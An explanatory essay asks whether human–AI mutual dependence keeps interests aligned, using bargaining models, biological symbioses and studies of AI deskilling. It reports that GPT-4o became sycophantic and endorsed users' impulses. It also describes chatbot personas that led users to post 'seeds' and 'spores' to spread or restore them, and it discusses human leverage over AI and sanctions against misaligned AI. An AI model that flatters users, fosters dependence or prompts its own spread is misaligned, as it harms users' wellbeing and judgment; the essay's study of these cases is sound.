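# Does mutual dependence between humans and AI systems produce lasting alignment of interests?

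## The idea that needing each other keeps humans and AI on good terms

Human–AI mutualism is the idea that people and AI will stay on good terms because each has something the other needs. AI systems run on chips, electricity and repair work that people supply, and people rely on AI for a growing share of their own work. On this view, either side would harm itself by ruining the other, so the relationship stays good for both even if AI becomes far more capable than people and doesn't care about them. The word "mutualism" comes from biology, where it means a relationship between species that benefits both, but people had applied the idea to machines before the word existed.

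### Butler, Licklider, and Farmer and Belin

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler argued that machines were improving so much faster than animals and plants that they would one day rule the earth. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thought this might turn out rather well. People mostly treat their animals kindly because they need them, and he wrote that "the machines will treat us kindly" for the same reason. They would need people to feed them, mend them when they were sick and build their young.

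Butler's list of well-treated animals included sheep, which people need and also eat. Butler saw the problem and replied that meat-eating had, on balance, made animals happier, and that machines could not eat people anyway. This is not very reassuring, because needing a species is a much stronger reason to keep it in existence than to be kind to each member. Butler also wrote that machines would depend on people to reproduce only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", and that people had every interest in developing those organs. The letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

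J. C. R. Licklider brought the biological comparison into computing in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which opens with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae feed inside the fig. Licklider hoped people and computers would form an equally close partnership. People would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the searching, calculating and plotting. Licklider had logged a sample of working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, mostly on clerical jobs that a machine could do better.

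The partnership thus depended on a difference in abilities, which Licklider did not expect to last. He called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm" because machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider concluded that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He qualified even his claim that people would set the goals with "at least in the early years".

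Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that living things designed by humans would appear within fifty to a hundred years. The nearest examples at the time, computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms, needed people to create them. Farmer and Belin did not consider this dependence unusual, since many natural organisms cannot exist without others. They expected people to keep redesigning their artificial partners to benefit both. But they thought control over the design could later pass to the artificial partners themselves, which would become "self-modifying, autonomous tools" and might compete with humans.

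The people who first described this partnership all expected the dependence to end. Butler, Farmer and Belin also expected people to help end it, because machines are more useful when they need less looking after.

### Being needed, being better off and being cared for

Boucher, James and Keeler (1982), in *The Ecology of Mutualism*, define a mutualism as an interaction between species that benefits both. They trace the term to an 1875 book by the Belgian zoologist Pierre van Beneden, who probably had in mind the mutual-aid societies that workers in France and Belgium were setting up. "Symbiosis" means only that two organisms live in close association, so Licklider's word leaves open who benefits. Boucher and colleagues also caution that biologists had usually identified mutualisms by describing what the partners exchange, and that few had measured whether both did better as a result. Similarly,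 a list of what people and AI supply to each other doesn't show that both are better off.

A restaurant and a food-delivery company can illustrate the other terms. If the company brings in new customers for a commission and both businesses earn more than they would have alone, the relationship is a *mutualism*. If the company gains while the restaurant earns less than it would have alone, the relationship is a *parasitism*. The restaurant's *dependence* on the company is the amount it would lose if the deliveries stopped, and the company's dependence on the restaurant is what it would lose if the meals stopped. *Leverage* is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to impose a cost on it. For example, a popular restaurant can take its menu off the app, and an angry one can complain to the local paper. The two have an *alignment of interests* to the extent that what is good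 for one is also good for the other. A commission set as a percentage of sales aligns their interests in selling more meals, but not their interests in how large the percentage should be.

Nobody at the delivery company has to care about the cook for this to work. Alignment of interests depends on circumstances and can vanish when those circumstances change, for instance when the company opens its own kitchen. People's care for each other becomes evident when their interests diverge. If the company's owner were the cook's sister, she might keep the commission low even though the restaurant would have put up with a higher one.

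People who call an AI "aligned" often mean that it gives weight to human welfare for its own sake. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) expresses that weight as a number between 0 and 1. An AI at 0 gives people resources only in exchange for what they provide. The number summarises what a system reliably does, whether or not it has inner experience. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses "aligned" for behaviour that serves people even though it somewhat reduces the AI's own replication, whatever the reason for it.

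### How an acceptable deal can be worse than never having met

A relationship is a mutualism if both sides do better than their *no-interaction baseline*, which is how well each would do if the other had never existed. Bargaining depends instead on each side's *disagreement point*, which is how well it would do if the two stopped cooperating now. The baseline and the disagreement point are easy to confuse because they are often the same at the start of a relationship.

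Suppose the restaurant cleared $1,000 a week before the delivery company came to town. Without this restaurant, the company would earn $300 a week in the neighbourhood from orders to other kitchens. Together they make $1,500 a week, which is $200 more than they make apart. They split the difference evenly, so each gains $100.

Five years later, most of the town orders through the app and has lost the habit of phoning, so the restaurant would make only $400 if it left. The two still make $1,500 together and still split the gain from cooperating evenly, but that gain is now $800 because the restaurant would make so much less on its own than before.

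| Weekly earnings | Restaurant | Delivery company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the two had never met | $1,000 | $300 |
| Under the first-year deal | $1,100 | $400 |
| If they part in the fifth year | $400 | $300 |
| Under the fifth-year deal | $800 | $700 |

Both sides should accept the fifth-year deal, since each does $400 better than by walking away. The restaurant is nevertheless $200 a week worse off than if the company had never existed. Nobody cheated, and the rule for dividing the gains never changed. Mutual dependence increased, since each side stood to lose $100 from a break in the first year and $400 in the fifth. Over the same period, the relationship went from mutualism to parasitism. These labels describe a relationship at one moment, and the relationship may change, as *Symbiosis and the Anthropocene* points out about biological cases.

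Mohseni applies the same distinction to people and AI. A bargain guarantees people only what they would have if cooperation broke down, and that can be less than they had before AI. Even without a war, an AI population that can outbid people for land, energy and materials leaves them less to fall back on. Institutions are also likely to forget how to run without AI, much like the lost habit of phoning.

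### The hope and the argument against it

Some writers now give other reasons to hope that people will do well whatever AI cares about. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that humans may always be needed for well-paid work however good AI gets, though he says this isn't certain. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate because people set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that if the same law binds people and robots, people can live comfortably on a kind of retirement income. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton holds the opposing view that only the AI's care for people matters, and says that an AI that does not care for people as a mother cares for her baby will replace them.

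Mohseni sides with Hinton's view and reaches it by an argument with four premises. In plain words they are:

1. A mutualism between humans and AI lasts only while humans are better off than they were before AI.
2. Humans are better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them.
3. As AI grows more capable, humans cease to have enough leverage.
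4. AI stays sufficiently aligned only while misaligned systems reliably meet with sanctions, meaning losses of any kind, as when a developer retires a system or customers leave it.

The first three premises together imply that, as AI grows more capable, the mutualism comes to depend entirely on the AI's alignment. Adding the fourth implies that it comes to depend on the sanctions that keep AI aligned. If the argument is sound, mutual dependence can give people time to align AI but cannot replace aligning it. This conclusion allows for a very good future with AI that cares about people, and it does not imply that AI will turn on them. An AI that neither needed people nor wanted anything they had might also leave them as they were, which would end the mutualism without taking away anything people had before AI.

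The premise that a mutualism must leave humans better off is true by definition, so no observation could refute it. But one can dispute what "better off" is measured against. Mohseni uses the world before AI, because the hope is that people will gain from AI's company, and grants that judging by fair division would change the verdict on some outcomes. Biologists can test a related question, whether partners that need each other are in fact better off together, by separating them.

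In Mohseni's bargaining model, it is a theorem that people need either leverage or an aligned AI. The proof leaves open how well the model's assumptions fit real relations between humans and AI. The model can apply without any actual negotiation, as long as each side can affect how the other fares. Some of the results also require that how the gains are split depends on what each side would have if cooperation stopped. Biological partnerships in which one side can cut off a partner that stops providing benefits also offer a rough check on the fit.

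The argument assumes that people's leverage over AI will shrink, and this is the premise most open to factual dispute. The relevant evidence is what AI still needs from people and how quickly that list is getting shorter. AI's intellectual feats are weaker evidence than they seem, because a system can be superhuman at mathematics and still be unable to replace a burnt-out electrical transformer. Lo and Zhao mention that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a famous mathematics problem, but all of those agents ran on hardware that people had built and kept supplied with power. Growing capability more directly weakens the other kind of leverage, which is people's ability to damage an AI. If the damage they can do stays fixed while the AI's output grows, the threat matters less and less.

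The premise about sanctions is also a result in a model, and it holds if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves displace variants that keep fewer. Other models of selection can show how much the result depends on that condition. The rest can be checked against the record of what developers, customers and governments do when a system misbehaves, and how often they notice.

### How far the comparison with biology goes

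Biologists have watched real partnerships persist, end and turn parasitic, which nobody has yet been able to do with humans and advanced AI. But the comparison is limited, because natural selection acts on fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves, whereas companies design, train and sell AI systems and keep the ones customers will pay for. Butler noticed this difference in 1863, when he remarked that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. That is closer to dog breeding than to the evolution of fig wasps. Selection can still operate without anyone intending it, because, as Lo and Zhao point out, AI systems whose behaviour gets them copied more often become more common. That behaviour may or may not benefit people.

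Fitness is also a poor measure of what people hope for. The farm chicken is one of the most successful birds ever by number of offspring, but few people would want its life. Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve far faster than natural ones, since a designer can write an improvement straight into the next generation. The pace of change in biological partnerships is therefore no guide to how long a human–AI partnership might last. Unlike fig trees, people can foresee a change and may be able to secure terms in advance, but an AI capable of planning could also foresee what it would gain by needing people less.

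Biological cases are stronger evidence when they test a general rule. If the hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms rests on the principle that partners who need each other do each other good, a single well-studied pair in which one partner needs the other but gains nothing from it is enough to disprove that principle.

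## Dependence without benefit

The cell biologist Kwang Jeon's amoebae come close to being such a pair. In the 1960s, rod-shaped bacteria infected one of his strains of *Amoeba proteus*. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) reports that the infected amoebae were at first smaller, grew more slowly and starved more easily, and that the infection killed some of them. Jeon cultured the survivors for five years without selecting for any trait. By then they grew at a normal rate, although each carried as many bacteria as before.

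The infected amoebae had also lost the ability to live without the bacteria. Warming them to about 27°C, which uninfected amoebae tolerate well, removed the bacteria, and the amoebae died within two weeks. Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, checked that the missing bacteria were the cause by injecting bacteria back into the deprived cells. Early injections revived the cells, but after longer deprivation the damage was permanent, and even a new nucleus didn't help. Jeon also swapped nuclei between the infected strain and its uninfected ancestors, and found that nuclei from the infected strain could no longer survive without the bacteria. This showed that the amoebae themselves had changed, not just that the bacteria had become milder. In newly infected amoebae, dependence developed within 18 months, or about 200 cell generations.

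Nobody knows why the amoebae die without their bacteria. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, gives the explanation biologists long favoured, that the bacteria switch off an amoeba gene for an essential enzyme and then supply the enzyme themselves. The bacteria do switch off that gene, but the amoeba makes the enzyme from a second gene of its own. Amoebae stripped of their bacteria die even though they have as much of the enzyme as before.

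The uninfected strain provides a no-interaction baseline, which biologists can rarely observe directly. Compared with it, the infected amoebae grow no faster, and they cope less well with starvation, overfeeding and heat. Sørensen and colleagues nevertheless call the outcome a mutualism, since amoeba and bacterium now do better together than apart. This compares the partnership with the disagreement point, but the infection itself made the amoeba's disagreement point so bad. The bacteria may protect amoebae from some danger that exists in ponds and not in laboratory dishes, but on the evidence so far, the amoebae became dependent without gaining any benefit.

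### A wasp that cannot make eggs alone

Jeon's amoebae lived in dishes, but something similar happened in the wild to *Asobara tabida*, a small wasp whose young eat fruit-fly larvae from the inside. Its cells contain *Wolbachia*, bacteria that pass from mother to offspring in the egg. In *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* (2001), Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues found *Wolbachia* in every wasp they tested from 13 populations. Females cured with antibiotics produced no mature eggs. The cured wasps were otherwise normal in size and movement, and cured males were fertile. The same treatment did not affect the eggs of a closely related wasp that doesn't carry *Wolbachia*, so the antibiotic itself probably wasn't the cause.

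The wasps carry three strains of *Wolbachia*. In *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2004) used low doses of antibiotic to breed lines that had lost one or two of them. Only one strain was needed to produce eggs. Females with all three strains had about 254 eggs each, those with only the essential strain had 255, and those with none had zero. The result held 12 generations after the treatment. The need is weaker in some populations. *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis* reports that cured females from a Canadian population make a few eggs, though these abort.

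The wasp's ancestors must have made eggs without help, so the need arose after the bacteria arrived. Dedeine and colleagues considered several explanations. The bacterium might leave a poison in every egg and supply the antidote only in daughters that inherit it. Or it might have been able to do part of the work of making eggs, so the wasp's own gene for that work could decay without harming it. A third possibility is that the bacterium disturbed egg production and the wasp evolved a correction, which now does damage when the bacterium is absent. Pannebakker, Loppin and colleagues (2007), in *Parasitic inhibition of cell death facilitates symbiosis*, found that *Wolbachia* interferes with the process by which the wasp's cells kill themselves, which disease-causing microbes commonly target. That fits the third explanation well but doesn't exclude the others.

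The wasp might escape its dependence by evolving resistance to a poison, but a decayed gene is much harder to recover.

It is also possible that the essential strain once helped the wasps lay more eggs, but it could have spread without helping them. The other two strains kill about 78 per cent of the daughters when a male that carries them mates with a female that doesn't. Uninfected females therefore leave fewer daughters than infected ones, and the essential strain may have spread only because infected females carried it along with the other two.

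### How plasmids make their own loss fatal

The poison-and-antidote arrangement is speculative in the wasp, but biologists know it well from plasmids. These are small pieces of DNA, usually rings, that live inside bacteria and copy themselves separately from the chromosome. Some help the bacterium, for instance by carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. All of them take resources to maintain, and a bacterium that has no use for a plasmid would often grow faster without it.

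A plasmid can disappear when its host divides. If a cell has *n* copies and each goes at random to one of the two daughters, the chance that one daughter gets none is 2<sup>1−*n*</sup>. With ten copies this is 1 in 512, but with two copies it is 1 in 2. Many plasmids that exist in few copies have machinery for sending a copy to each side. Many also carry a pair of genes, which *Beyond bactericidal*, a review of ways to rid bacteria of plasmids, describes in the following way:

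1. One gene makes a toxin that lasts a long time, and the other makes an antitoxin that breaks down quickly.
2. As long as the plasmid is there, the cell keeps making fresh antitoxin and the toxin does no harm.
3. If a daughter cell gets no plasmid, it still inherits some of both substances from its mother.
4. The cell's enzymes soon destroy the antitoxin, and the cell cannot make any more.
5. The remaining toxin kills the cell or stops it growing.

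A plasmid that kills cells when they lose it can persist whether or not it benefits them. Similarly, a cloud-storage company could keep customers despite poor service if it wiped their computers when they cancelled.

The trick helps the plasmid less than it seems to. As *A mathematician's guide to plasmids* points out, a daughter cell without the plasmid is lost to the plasmid whether it lives or dies. Killing it maintains the proportion of cells that carry the plasmid without increasing their number. This helps the plasmid mainly when food or space is short, because the dead cell leaves more for its relatives. Researchers also dispute whether the cells really die. *Post-segregational Killing and Phage Inhibition Are Not Mediated by Cell Death* argues that the early experiments showed little killing at realistic amounts of toxin, and that the first such system discovered only stopped cells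 from dividing. "Fatal" may therefore be too strong for many plasmids, though a cell that cannot divide still loses the competition with cells that can.

### How partners come to need each other

Many partners do supply something valuable. Sullivan's examples include the bedbug, which lives on blood and whose *Wolbachia* bacteria supply the B vitamins that blood lacks. Sullivan suggests distinguishing such cases from addictive ones by how old the function is. Leafhopper embryos that lose their bacteria fail to grow abdominal segments, but insects had segments long before leafhoppers had these bacteria, so the bacteria probably created the need they now meet. This test is good at identifying acquired needs but less good at showing that the partner is useless, because a host may also lose an old ability when a partner does the job better or more efficiently.

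A partner can come to depend on a relationship that never benefits it. Sørensen and colleagues describe *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism that keeps green algae inside it and takes sugar from them. The algae grow more slowly inside than outside at every level of light, yet in some populations neither partner can live without the other. A 1998 model by Law and Dieckmann offers a possible explanation. A free-living organism must use resources to avoid capture. If defence takes enough of them, the organism does better as a captive than free among captors, so selection favours staying, even though it would do better still if there were no captors.

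Partnerships that begin badly can improve. Sachs and colleagues reconstructed the family tree of bacteria and inferred that, of 42 that now benefit their hosts, 32 descended from parasites. Dependence can also end. In *The Evolution of Mutualistic Dependence*, Chomicki, Kiers and Renner (2020) reviewed why some organisms come to rely heavily on partners while others remain autonomous or become so again. They found evidence that less dependent partners return to autonomy more often, and that mualisms in which a partner cannot live alone vary less with circumstances. Dependence therefore seems to make good partnerships steadier, and the amoebae, wasps and algae suggest that it can also steady bad ones.

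### Doctors, programmers and students who use AI

Sullivan also sees addictive symbiosis in ordinary life, with bottled water as the main example. As more people bought it, builders installed fewer drinking fountains, and one university in Florida opened a football stadium with none. People there needed bottled water because it had become popular. AI could create needs in the same way, by doing a job until people can no longer do it themselves.

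The best-known evidence that this is happening comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths, which doctors then used in some examinations but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

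In the examinations that used AI, the figure was 25.3 per cent, which is also lower than before the centres introduced AI. This is weak evidence that the doctors, like the amoebae, became dependent without benefiting, because nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods or to AI, and the patients may have differed. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors, of whom there were only 19, may have been hurried or tired. Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44 per cent of patients with AI and 36 per cent without. It is therefore more likely that doctors benefit from AI but lose some of their unaided skill.

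For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which they asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people will still need for checking the AI's work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

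Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than people who let it write everything. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners. The experiment was also small and covered a single session, so we don't know whether the gap would last.

A larger experiment supports the idea that how people use AI matters. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey either an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI for their mathematics practice. Both chatbots greatly improved the students' performance during practice. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI, while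 those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well. So AI help doesn't inevitably reduce unaided skill, though a product that gives hints instead of answers may be hard to sell.

People can lose a skill and be no worse off overall. Few mind that they can't do long division quickly, because calculators are cheap, reliable and made by many companies. A lost skill matters when the AI is unavailable, makes mistakes that nobody can catch, or becomes expensive. Unlike the wasp, people can regain a lost ability by practising, as a rusty doctor might. Recovery is harder if the people who could have taught the skill have retired and their successors never learned it.

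### GPT-4o and the people who wanted to keep it

People can also come to depend on AI for company. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for over a year, and many users became attached to it. On 25 April 2025 an update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had found the new version's behaviour slightly off, but the company released it because users in early tests had seemed to like it.

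When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested, many under the slogan #keep4o, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring it back for paying subscribers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. One reason it gave was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure was bound to be low, since only subscribers could choose the model and most users don't pay. A petition to keep GPT-4o drew about 20,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

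Huiqian Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the August campaign. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o and found its replacement inadequate. Others had lost what they regarded as a companion. Many were angriest about not being given a choice.

The users described GPT-4o as patient and warm, and said it had helped them through loneliness, illness or grief when nobody else was there. Their dependence on it is not a reason to dismiss these accounts. *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) examined about 1,500 popular posts from an online forum for people with AI partners. Roughly a quarter described a clear benefit to the writer's life, while just under a tenth mentioned emotional dependence. People who post there are probably the ones for whom things are going well, but they also know the most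 about what having an AI partner is like.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT with GPT-4o daily for four weeks. At the end, those who had used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Several families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged a relative's suicide or delusions.

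Whether this was a mutualism depends on how the users would have fared if GPT-4o had never existed. Their distress when it disappeared shows how much they depended on it, but people grieve for bad habits as well as good friends, so it doesn't show that they were better off. The April update made plain that thumbs-up ratings can't settle the question either. I doubt that a single label fits all the users. For someone with nobody else to talk to, the relationship may well have been a mutualism, with OpenAI as the partner that gained a subscriber. (It is unclear whether GPT-4o itself could gain anything.) For someone whose delusions it fed, the relationship was a parasitism if OpenAI profited.

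### Personas that lead users to spread them

Some chatbot personas seem to have led their users to help them last or spread. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, collects cases from the spring of 2025 onwards, mostly involving GPT-4o. In long conversations, the chatbot took on a persona that claimed to have awakened and talked a great deal about spirals. Some users then posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others saved "spores", texts from which they could restore their own persona if they lost it. Users also started forums and published manifestos for AI rights, often in the persona's words. Lopez thought that most of these relationships, though not all, harmed the user, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs.

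The unintended selection that Lo and Zhao describe would favour personas that happen to get users to post prompts, even if no persona wants any of this.

There are good reasons to doubt that this explains much of what Lopez saw. Lopez found the cases by searching public posts, which turns up only personas whose users post. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how common the personas are or how the users were doing beforehand. The personas may also resemble each other because thousands of people interested in mysticism are talking to the same very agreeable model, and many of them would get similar answers without copying each other. For a persona to spread by itself, each user who posts a seed would have to lead, on average, at least one more person to do the same. Lopez's examples show people posting seeds, but don't establish how often this led others to post them too.

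Many of these users said the persona had given them companionship or a sense of purpose. If they were right, and the persona "gained" copies the way a gene does, the relationship was a kind of mutualism. If they ended up isolated and deluded, it was parasitism. If a user had an odd few weeks and then lost interest, it was probably neither.

### What dependence secures

Dependence makes it harder for partners to separate. If both would lose heavily from a break, they have a reason to tolerate periods of conflict and to avoid destroying each other. To that extent, the hope that needing each other will keep people and AI on good terms is sound. But they would lose just as much by leaving a bad relationship, so dependence protects the relationship without improving it.

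Dependence also weakens whichever side depends more, because that side will accept worse terms before it leaves. A hospital whose doctors find fewer adenomas without AI than they did before they had it is in a similar position to the restaurant whose customers had stopped phoning. The hospital could protect itself by having its doctors do some examinations unaided, or by making sure it can switch suppliers.

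GPT-4o's users had enough influence in August 2025 to get the model back, and their attachment kept it in ChatGPT for another six months. The model didn't have to plan this or care about it. By February 2026, however, OpenAI needed those users much less than they needed GPT-4o, and it didn't depend on the model itself, so it could switch the model off even though this would disappoint them. A society that depended on an AI as heavily as those users did would find it much harder to switch the AI off, even if it wished the AI had never been built.

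## Rewards and sanctions that keep a partner cooperative

Dependence doesn't make a partner cooperate, so biologists have looked for other things that might. Much of their evidence comes from peas, beans and other legumes, which house bacteria called rhizobia in small swellings on their roots called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen gas, which plants can't use, into a form they can use, and the plant feeds the bacteria in return. The bacteria make far more usable nitrogen than they need, and this takes energy they could otherwise use to multiply.

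A strain that took the food and skipped the work should therefore leave more descendants than its neighbours. Biologists call such a partner a "cheat", without implying intent. Cheating would weaken the plant, but several strains usually share a plant, so they would all bear the damage while only the cheat benefited. Suppose skipping the work lets a strain multiply 10 per cent more each season. If it starts as one bacterium in a thousand, it will be half of the population after about 73 seasons, and the plants will eventually get almost no nitrogen. Yet partnerships like this one are very old; plants and root fungi, for example, have traded for more than 400 million years.

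Biologists have proposed two main ways to keep a partner cooperative. One is to sanction partners that fail to deliver, and the other is *partner choice*, or directing trade or rewards to the better of several possible partners. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* separates them by timing. A legume chooses partners when it forms nodules with only some strains of bacteria, and it sanctions them later by giving less to nodules that perform poorly. In practice the two overlap, because giving more to good partners often means giving less to bad ones.

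A mild sanction can be enough if few cheats escape it. If cheating increases a strain's offspring by a fraction *g*, it becomes a disadvantage once cheats lose, on average, more than *g*/(1 + *g*) of their offspring. For a gain of 10 per cent, that threshold is about 9 per cent. The average includes cheats that escape, so a plant that caught only one cheat in ten would have to take about 91 per cent of that cheat's offspring.

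### Soybeans whose bacteria could not deliver

Legumes can't reliably keep bad strains of bacteria out of their roots, so they would need to sanction them later. In 2003 the biologist Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested whether soybeans do. They used a single good strain and kept some of the bacteria from supplying much nitrogen, because good and bad strains differ in many other ways that would have made a comparison hard to interpret. To do this, they replaced the nitrogen in the air, which makes up almost four-fifths of it, with argon, a gas the bacteria can't use. They estimated that this cut nitrogen production to about 1 per cent of normal. They applied the treatment to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules.

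In all three experiments, preventing the bacteria from supplying nitrogen cut their reproduction by about half. Fewer of them also escaped into the surrounding sand or water. When the researchers crushed nodules and put the bacteria into sterile sand, fewer of those that had been kept from supplying nitrogen survived the next five months. The experiments on half-roots and single nodules allowed the researchers to compare working and failing nodules on the same plant. The working nodules grew heavier, so the plant was putting more resources into them.

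The plant probably did this by reducing the nodules' oxygen supply. Each nodule has a barrier that the plant can make more or less permeable, and within 48 hours the failing nodules were letting in less oxygen and had less of it inside. If the plant had mainly cut off the bacteria's sugar, they would have used less oxygen, and the level inside the nodules would have risen.

A shortage of nitrogen in the bacteria themselves is unlikely to explain why they multiplied less. Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1 per cent of normal production would have let them quadruple in the ten days of the single-nodule experiment. A better objection is that argon prevents delivery without saving the bacteria much energy, because the enzyme that normally makes usable nitrogen keeps using energy to make hydrogen. A real cheat would save that energy, so its net loss might be smaller than half. Chen, Raisin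 and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, came closer to testing real cheating by also using mutant bacteria whose enzyme was defective. The plants, relatives of alfalfa, responded by shutting down parts of the partnership and activating their defences.

Real cheats may also escape some sanctions by sharing a nodule with a better strain. Each nodule in the soybean experiments held one strain, but *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that nodules with several strains are common in wild lupines. It also reports that soybeans only partially sanction a nodule that produces an intermediate amount of nitrogen, as a mixed one would. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that peas sanction whole nodules, not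 individual cells.

### Fig trees and wasps that arrive without pollen

Researchers can use figs to test whether stronger sanctions go with less cheating. A fig is a hollow ball lined with tiny flowers. A female wasp crawls in, lays eggs in some flowers, pollinates those and others, and dies there. Each flower produces either a seed or a young wasp, and the young females later carry pollen to another tree. In some fig species, the trees make so much pollen that departing wasps can hardly avoid carrying it. In others, the wasps have to collect pollen with their front legs, pack it into pockets on their bodies and place it on the flowers of the next fig. These wasps could skip this work and still lay eggs.

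In *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, Jandér and Herre (2010) studied six fig species near the Panama Canal. They produced wasps without pollen by cutting the male flowers out of nearly ripe figs before the female wasps emerged. They then let one wasp, with or without pollen, into each experimental fig and counted its offspring.

Wasps that arrived without pollen had as many offspring as those that carried it in the two fig species whose wasps pick up pollen without effort, but fewer in the four whose wasps have to work to collect it. Trees of those four species dropped many of the unpollinated figs, which killed the larvae inside, and fewer wasps developed in the figs that stayed. In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs were only 2.8 per cent as likely to ripen as pollinated ones, and those that did ripen produced about a twentieth as many wasps.

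Jandér and Herre also checked thousands of wild wasps for pollen. All 2,151 wasps from the two effortless species carried some. The other four species differed:

| Fig species | Offspring a lone wasp loses by bringing no pollen | Wasps that are alone in their fig | Wild wasps without pollen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *F. popenoei* | 33% | 7% | 5.0% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 56% | 71% | 1.0% |
| *F. nymphaefolia* | 84% | 24% | 0.3% |
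| *F. citrifolia* | 99.9% | 52% | 0.3% |

Wasps without pollen were most common in the tree species with the weakest sanctions. Four species is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that cheating did not simply lead trees to evolve harsher sanctions. If it had, the species with the most cheats should have had the harshest sanctions.

Wasps in *F. popenoei* also rarely have a fig to themselves, so a wasp without pollen can benefit from another's work. If sharing a fig protected such a wasp completely, its average loss would be about 2 per cent in *F. popenoei* and 52 per cent in *F. citrifolia*. Wasps spend 2 to 5 per cent of their time inside a fig placing pollen, so in *F. popenoei* the time saved might make up for the loss from the sanction. This is speculative, because nobody knows whether wasps gain anything by leaving pollen behind or whether their daughters inherit the habit,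 and the proportion of wasps alone in a fig did not by itself predict cheating across the four species. But Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) are right that when several partners share a fig or a nodule, a sanction on the whole of it also punishes cooperative partners and partly protects cheats.

When a tree sanctions a wasp that is already dead, it probably isn't punishing anything. Plants in general drop flowers that haven't been pollinated, because those flowers would waste resources. Jandér and colleagues (2016) point out that sanctions often use existing ways of moving resources away from less productive parts. Such a sanction saves the host resources, which is enough to explain why the host applies it.

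### Partners that can both go elsewhere

A soybean can starve its bacteria of oxygen, and according to Discover's *The world's biggest market and it's underground*, the bacteria cannot retaliate. The sanction therefore protects the plant without ensuring that the bacteria get a good deal. Plants and root fungi, which trade phosphorus and other minerals from the fungi for sugar from the plants, are more evenly matched because each can trade with several partners.

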